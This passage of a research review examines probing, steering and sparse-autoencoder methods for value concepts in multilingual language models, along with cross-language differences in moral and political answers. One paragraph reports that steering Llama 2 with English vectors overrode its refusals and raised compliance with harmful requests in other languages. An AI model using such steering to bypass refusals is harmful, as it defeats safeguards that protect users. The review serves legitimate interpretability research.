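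Researchers still use control tasks, including for languages other than English, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticizes control tasks as artificial memory exercises that hardly resemble language. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label.

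A similar control for concept vectors would randomly choose which text in each training pair counts as positive. The differences between the texts would then mostly cancel out, and over many repetitions the vectors should rank unseen pairs no better than chance. High accuracy with the real labels would therefore show that the pairs differ in some consistent way.

High selectivity would not show what a vector detects. A vector that detected talk of weapons would pass a selectivity test as easily as one that detected harm. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

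### When probing and steering disagree

Even if a probe detects the right concept, the model may make little use of it. Liga and colleagues showed their models five examples, then asked what each phrase was "a matter of". The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category, such as morality or etiquette, 81 to 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then removed the direction for moral words from one layer in eight of the smaller models, or replaced it with the direction for another category. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11 per cent. Other layers may hold the same information, so the test could understate how much the models use it.

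*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) compared probing and steering across languages, using grammar instead of values. The study used XGLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, and pairs of sentences in 17 languages that differed only in whether the verb agreed with its subject. Rahbar trained a probe in each language to recognise correct sentences, then tested it on the other 16. The probes transferred less well between languages with more dissimilar syntax (correlation −0.66).

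This trend could mean that the model represents agreement less similarly in distant languages, but we can't tell from the study how much of it comes from bad probes. The probes also did worse in their own language the more it differed from the others (a correlation of −0.74), and in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic they did no better than guessing. Without those four languages, the correlation between distance and transfer weakened to −0.47. But the four are among the five most distant languages, so removing them narrows the range of distances, which can weaken a correlation by itself.

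To test steering, Rahbar added one language's direction while the model read sentences in another, then compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Rahbar measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences. A language's own direction raised this difference by 6.21 more than random directions did, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 500 (e^6.21). Directions from other languages raised it by 2.85, a factor of about 17.

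The steering effect showed no reliable trend with distance. The correlation was −0.22, with a p-value of 0.0006 if all 272 language combinations are treated as independent. But they come from only 17 languages, and a test that accounts for this gave a p-value of 0.155. A sample this small could easily miss a modest trend, so the result doesn't show that steering works equally well at every distance.

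The grammar results may not apply to values. Languages mark agreement in very different ways, and some, such as Chinese, don't mark it on the verb at all. A value such as loyalty doesn't depend on verb endings. The study also covers only one model and one layer.

But the same statistical problems affect Xu and colleagues' comparison across languages. The vectors they compared differ in accuracy, and their correlations with ancestry and syntax count 66 pairs of languages as independent observations, although the pairs come from only 12 languages.

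In the same study, steering the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with English vectors raised compliance with harmful requests in eleven other languages from an average of 6 per cent to 94 per cent, even though the English vectors differed in direction from those of the other languages. Steering with each language's own vectors raised it to 97 per cent. The researchers counted any coherent answer that did not open with a standard refusal phrase as compliance, and they did not test a random direction for comparison. The vectors may therefore have suppressed the model's tendency to refuse without changing how it represents harm.

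### Feature detectors trained on English

Some researchers look for concepts in the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of in the hidden states themselves. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the list to rebuild the hidden state:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

Here h is the hidden state, each f is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the features so that a few active ones can accurately rebuild each hidden state. If the training text is all in English, the features may not represent distinctions that matter only in other languages.

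*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) measured the effect of the language used to train autoencoders. For both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers trained one set of autoencoders on English Wikipedia and another, with the same design and amount of training, on equal shares of Wikipedia in 21 languages. They then used the autoencoders' features to control which language the models wrote in while translating and summarising. In Gemma, the multilingual set did better on every measure of language control and text quality. In Llama, the gains were smaller and mostly in quality.

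Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Llama model, had almost no useful effect at any layer, and its features separated languages less well than the raw hidden states did. The researchers attribute this to both its English-heavy training data and its design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of language as the matched comparison does.

Controlling the output language is probably especially hard for an autoencoder trained on English, since English text contains little that distinguishes French from Hindi. A feature for cruelty could form from English text and still respond to Hindi, if the model represents cruelty similarly in both. The disadvantage may therefore be smaller for values, which the study did not test. Researchers could test this by using both sets to detect the same value concept in Hindi. Until then, the lack of a feature for fairness in Hindi in an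 English-trained autoencoder is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Autoencoders can miss moral distinctions even in English. Liga and colleagues examined 14 sets of autoencoder features, which described whole prompts fairly well. But when the two prompts in a pair differed by only a few words, the features explained a median of 4 per cent of the variation in the difference between their hidden states.

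## Does a shared direction mean that a model holds the same values in every language?

A shared direction shows that a model can recognise a value in several languages, but the model may still give different moral advice in each. Models' answers to moral and political questions do vary by language, though how much they vary depends heavily on the test. This variation often does not match the differences between human populations.

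### Recognising, applying and weighing a value

Suppose a manager asks an employee whether a close friend's expense claim is correct. The employee knows the friend padded it and asks a model for advice, once in English and once in Korean. Telling the manager would be honest but disloyal. In both languages, the concept vectors give telling the manager a score of +3 for honesty and −2 for loyalty. The two languages share both directions exactly, so a probe would find no difference between them.

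The advice also depends on what the later layers do with these scores. A very simple version would be:

S = (w₁ × honesty) + (w₂ × loyalty)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the model gives to the two values, and the model advises telling the manager if S is above a threshold t. If both weights are 1 in English and t is 0, S is 3 − 2 = 1 and the model advises telling the manager. If the weight for loyalty is instead 2 in Korean, S is 3 − 4 = −1 and the model advises keeping quiet. The model recognises both values equally well in the two languages but weighs them differently.

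A higher threshold can have the same effect. If both weights are 1 in Korean but t is 2, S is still 1, which is below t, so the model again advises keeping quiet. This time it applies the values differently, because it recommends reporting a friend only when the case for doing so is stronger.

Real models need not follow such a formula, but the example shows that the usual tests can miss a difference in weights, because recognition accuracy and cosine similarity concern only the scores. Steering can provide some evidence about the weights. Raising the loyalty score by 1 changes S by 1 in English and by 2 in Korean when the weights differ, so unequal steering effects could indicate unequal weights. They could also come from a noisy vector or from a model that writes one of the languages badly.

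### Moral verdicts in English and Chinese

When a model judges a translated dilemma differently, the cause could be the language of the story or the language the model reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varies the two separately. It uses 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset. Nine models judged every story in four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the written reasoning in English or Chinese. Four more models judged stories only in the two conditions where the languages matched.

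In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

The researchers measured the percentage of stories in which a model condemned the narrator. Changing the language a model reasoned in shifted this percentage by an average of 7.16 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.88 on the Chinese ones, while changing the language of the story shifted it by 3.46 and 3.34 points. Models were generally more lenient than the human judges, and even more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese.

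These are net shifts, so ten verdicts that become harsher cancel out ten that become more lenient. When the researchers counted changed verdicts instead, the language of reasoning no longer had the dominant effect. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the language of the story altered more verdicts than changing the language of reasoning in seven of the nine models. The most likely explanation is that reasoning in Chinese mostly makes verdicts more lenient, while translating the story changes them in both directions.

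To find out what had changed, the researchers had five language models score each story for moral foundations such as care, loyalty and authority. They then fitted a formula to each model's verdicts in each condition:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + Σ β × m

P is the probability that the model condemns the narrator, and m is a story's score for one foundation. Each β is like a weight in the expenses example, and β₀, which measures general severity, is like the threshold. The weights ranked in much the same order across conditions (average correlation 0.88), but β₀ changed with the language of reasoning. The paper concludes that the models keep their priorities and change only how harshly they judge, which would be easier to correct than a change in priorities.

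This conclusion goes a bit too far, because a ranking ignores the size of the weights. For example, a dilemma might score +2 for honesty and −3 for loyalty. With weights of 3 and 1, S is 6 − 3 = 3. With weights of 3 and 2.5, honesty still ranks first, but S is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 and the advice reverses. The formula also can't separate how a model weighs a value from whether it recognises that value. If a model failed to identify loyalty as the subject of a Chinese story, its weight for loyalty would fall just as if it gave loyalty less importance. Reading the concept from the hidden states in the same experiment would help distinguish the two cases.

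The models' reasoning was also only about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, so they may have deliberated less in Chinese. Some models often didn't follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among those that mostly did, the reasoning language had 1.62 times the effect of the story language on the Chinese dilemmas, instead of about twice. Repeating the experiment with Google Translate gave similar results, so the choice of translator probably doesn't explain the results.

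### Political opinions

Models also answer political questionnaires differently in different languages, although two careful studies differ on how much. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, four times in each of three languages. The table shows the average economic scores, from −10 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right).

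| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model is left of centre in every language. But the three OpenAI models show almost no difference between generations when tested in English, and a large move to the left when tested in French. The questionnaire's official translations don't seem to explain this discrepancy. Of 13 shifts that did not depend on a handful of statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust when the researchers used new machine translations.

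Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found far smaller differences. They used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, and kept only the six of 15 models whose answers were reasonably stable under rewording. The models' overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian. A few single issues did show differences, such as more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian.

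GPT-3.5 appears in both studies, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Weeber and colleagues averaged over many wordings of each statement and reduced the answers to agree or disagree. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a four-point scale, so a difference in how strongly a model agrees, such as "agree" in one language and "strongly agree" in another, would show up only in their results.

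### Do the differences match human cultures?

If a model gives different moral answers in Czech and Chinese, it may have learned something about Czech and Chinese morality, or it may be worse at one of the languages. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) investigated this in XLM-R, an early multilingual model. The study put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and used principal component analysis to find a moral direction in the model. Scores along this direction agreed fairly well with human ratings in all five languages tested, with correlations from 0.74 in Czech to 0.86 in English and Chinese.

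Some of the largest differences between languages were mistakes. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), XLM-R scored "pure poison" −0.69 in English but 0.65 in German, probably because the German word for poison, "Gift", is spelled like the English word "gift". A model trained only on German scored the phrase −0.61. Someone who saw only the multilingual model's scores could have mistaken this vocabulary error for a difference in values.

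On a moral foundations questionnaire, the models' answers did not match the pattern of average human answers in any of the countries compared. Later studies of chat models report similar mismatches. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, in 107 languages, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The choices were between young and old people, for example, or between more and fewer lives, so they test fairly directly how models weigh competing considerations. The dilemmas come from an experiment that collected 40 million answers from people around the world. Few models matched human preferences well overall. The match varied between languages but was not clearly worse in those with little training data, so a shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the variation, at least in those older models.

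*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) argues that multilingual models don't impose English norms in every language, because their moral foundation scores in English differ significantly from those in other languages. This is evidence against complete uniformity, but a model's answers in another language can differ from its English answers without resembling what speakers of that language believe. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with survey data and found that the models made cultures look more alike, and more permissive, than they are. Multilingual models did no better than monolingual ones.

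The best evidence that models express culturally patterned values comes from Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. They compared models by their answers, not their hidden states. Starting from 87 values in psychology and sociology, they wrote 4,296 questions, such as whether to put one's own needs or the community's first. They paraphrased these, translated them into 25 languages and collected answers from 15 models. They then translated everything back into English so that the answers could not be told apart by language alone.

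Next, they trained a separate network, UniVaR, to turn answers into vectors. Training moves the vectors for answers from the same model in the same language closer together, and those from different combinations further apart. They then tested whether UniVaR could identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced a new set of questions and answers. It was right 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for guessing and 4.0 per cent for the best existing text representation.

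Different models' answers in the same language tended to cluster together. Answers in Chinese, Japanese and Korean were close to one another. So were answers in Indonesian, Malay and Arabic, which the researchers attribute to shared Islamic values. In one example, ChatGPT's answers about vaccination emphasised freedom of choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese.

But UniVaR learns whatever distinguishes the combinations, and its training relies on the assumption that these differences are values. Answers about family life might mention local customs or institutions, and machine translation can leave traces of the original language in the English version. The researchers checked for this with questions unrelated to values, such as a programming task, and accuracy dropped sharply. This rules out a general writing style as the main clue, but not clues that appear only in answers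 about society, so the clusters may partly reflect what people in each language write about.

### What a second language does to English concepts

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether adding a second training language changes how a model represents concepts in English. To isolate the effect of the added language, they trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters, that shared a design, tokenizer and source of English text. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

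Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated one model's space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each one fell along 50 contrasts, such as duty versus freedom. Even two English-only models differ on this measure if they start from different random numbers, so they subtracted that ordinary variation:

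excess = difference (English-only, bilingual) − average difference (English-only, English-only)

A bilingual model might also differ because it was trained on less English, for longer or on different documents. The researchers therefore matched either the amount of English or the total training, and ran each comparison once with shared English documents and once with separate ones. The median excess across the eight languages was positive in all four comparisons, ranging from 0.16 to 0.53.

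The effect is real but fairly small. When the amount of English was the same, two English-only models differed by 2.26 on average, and adding a second language increased that difference by about 7 or 8 per cent. When total training was the same, the increase was 10 to 17 per cent, but the bilingual models had seen only half as much English. Each bilingual model also had only one random start, so the results for single languages are uncertain.

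A control set of 100 ordinary physical words, including body parts, shifted by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.39 for the main concepts, so the effect was not specific to culture either. If training a model on Persian moves the English word "elbow" as much as the word "honour", the movement of "honour" is weak evidence about Persian ideas of honour. The researchers warn against treating a shift as a property of a language, its cultures or its speakers. They did not test whether the shifts change what a model writes.

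### Should English alignment carry over?

If training a model to be fair in English also makes it fairer in Hindi, speakers of Hindi benefit without a separate effort. But they may also get an English-speaking developer's idea of what fairness requires. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a similar tension between consensus and pluralism.

Weeber and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that alignment carries over between languages. They trained two small models, Phi-3.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, using only English statements from party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages tested. Carry-over can also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues used English vectors to override Llama 2's refusals in other languages.

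Values carry over less reliably to languages with little training data. Aziz and colleagues found that, in these languages, models often failed to refuse requests they could recognise as harmful. Weeber and colleagues tested only Western European languages with plenty of training data.

The same result from Weeber and colleagues supports the worry about imposing one culture's values. Surveys find that average political views differ considerably between European countries, but the models' answers hardly reflected these differences. Training in English also shifted the answers in every other language along with those in English. Training on translations may have a similar effect. Hämmerl and colleagues found that a version of XLM-R trained to match translated sentences gave much more similar moral scores across languages, and concluded that this "more or less" removed cultural differences.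 In the UniVaR study, Aya and JAIS, two models trained on a lot of translated text, also expressed similar values in different languages.

In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four methods of making a model's internal representations of different languages more alike, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and six languages. All four methods improved average accuracy on general knowledge, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but made the model worse at questions whose answer depends on the country, such as the emergency phone number. The method with the second-largest gain in general knowledge, 1.9 points, lost 3.4 points on these local questions.

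They also found that steering improved general knowledge most in the middle layers and local knowledge most in deeper ones. Steering the two sets of layers separately reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. This suggests that a model could share a concept across languages in its middle layers and still adapt its answer in deeper ones. However, local facts are only a rough stand-in for values. The test also removed the country's name from each question, so the model had to infer the country from the language. If it answered a Spanish question correctly for Mexico but not for Spain, the answer counted as an error.

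This dispute is more developed in medicine. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether models should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while doctors and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues found no studies that tested which approach serves patients better. They suggest that some answers, such as how a drug works, should be the same everywhere, while others, such as when to offer screening, can reasonably vary.

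Values would be harder to sort in this way, partly because people who share a language disagree about them. In the questionnaire data that Hämmerl and colleagues used, differences between individuals or political camps within Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic seemed larger than differences between the countries. So a model that matched the average view in each language would still give a wrong picture of what many of its users value.
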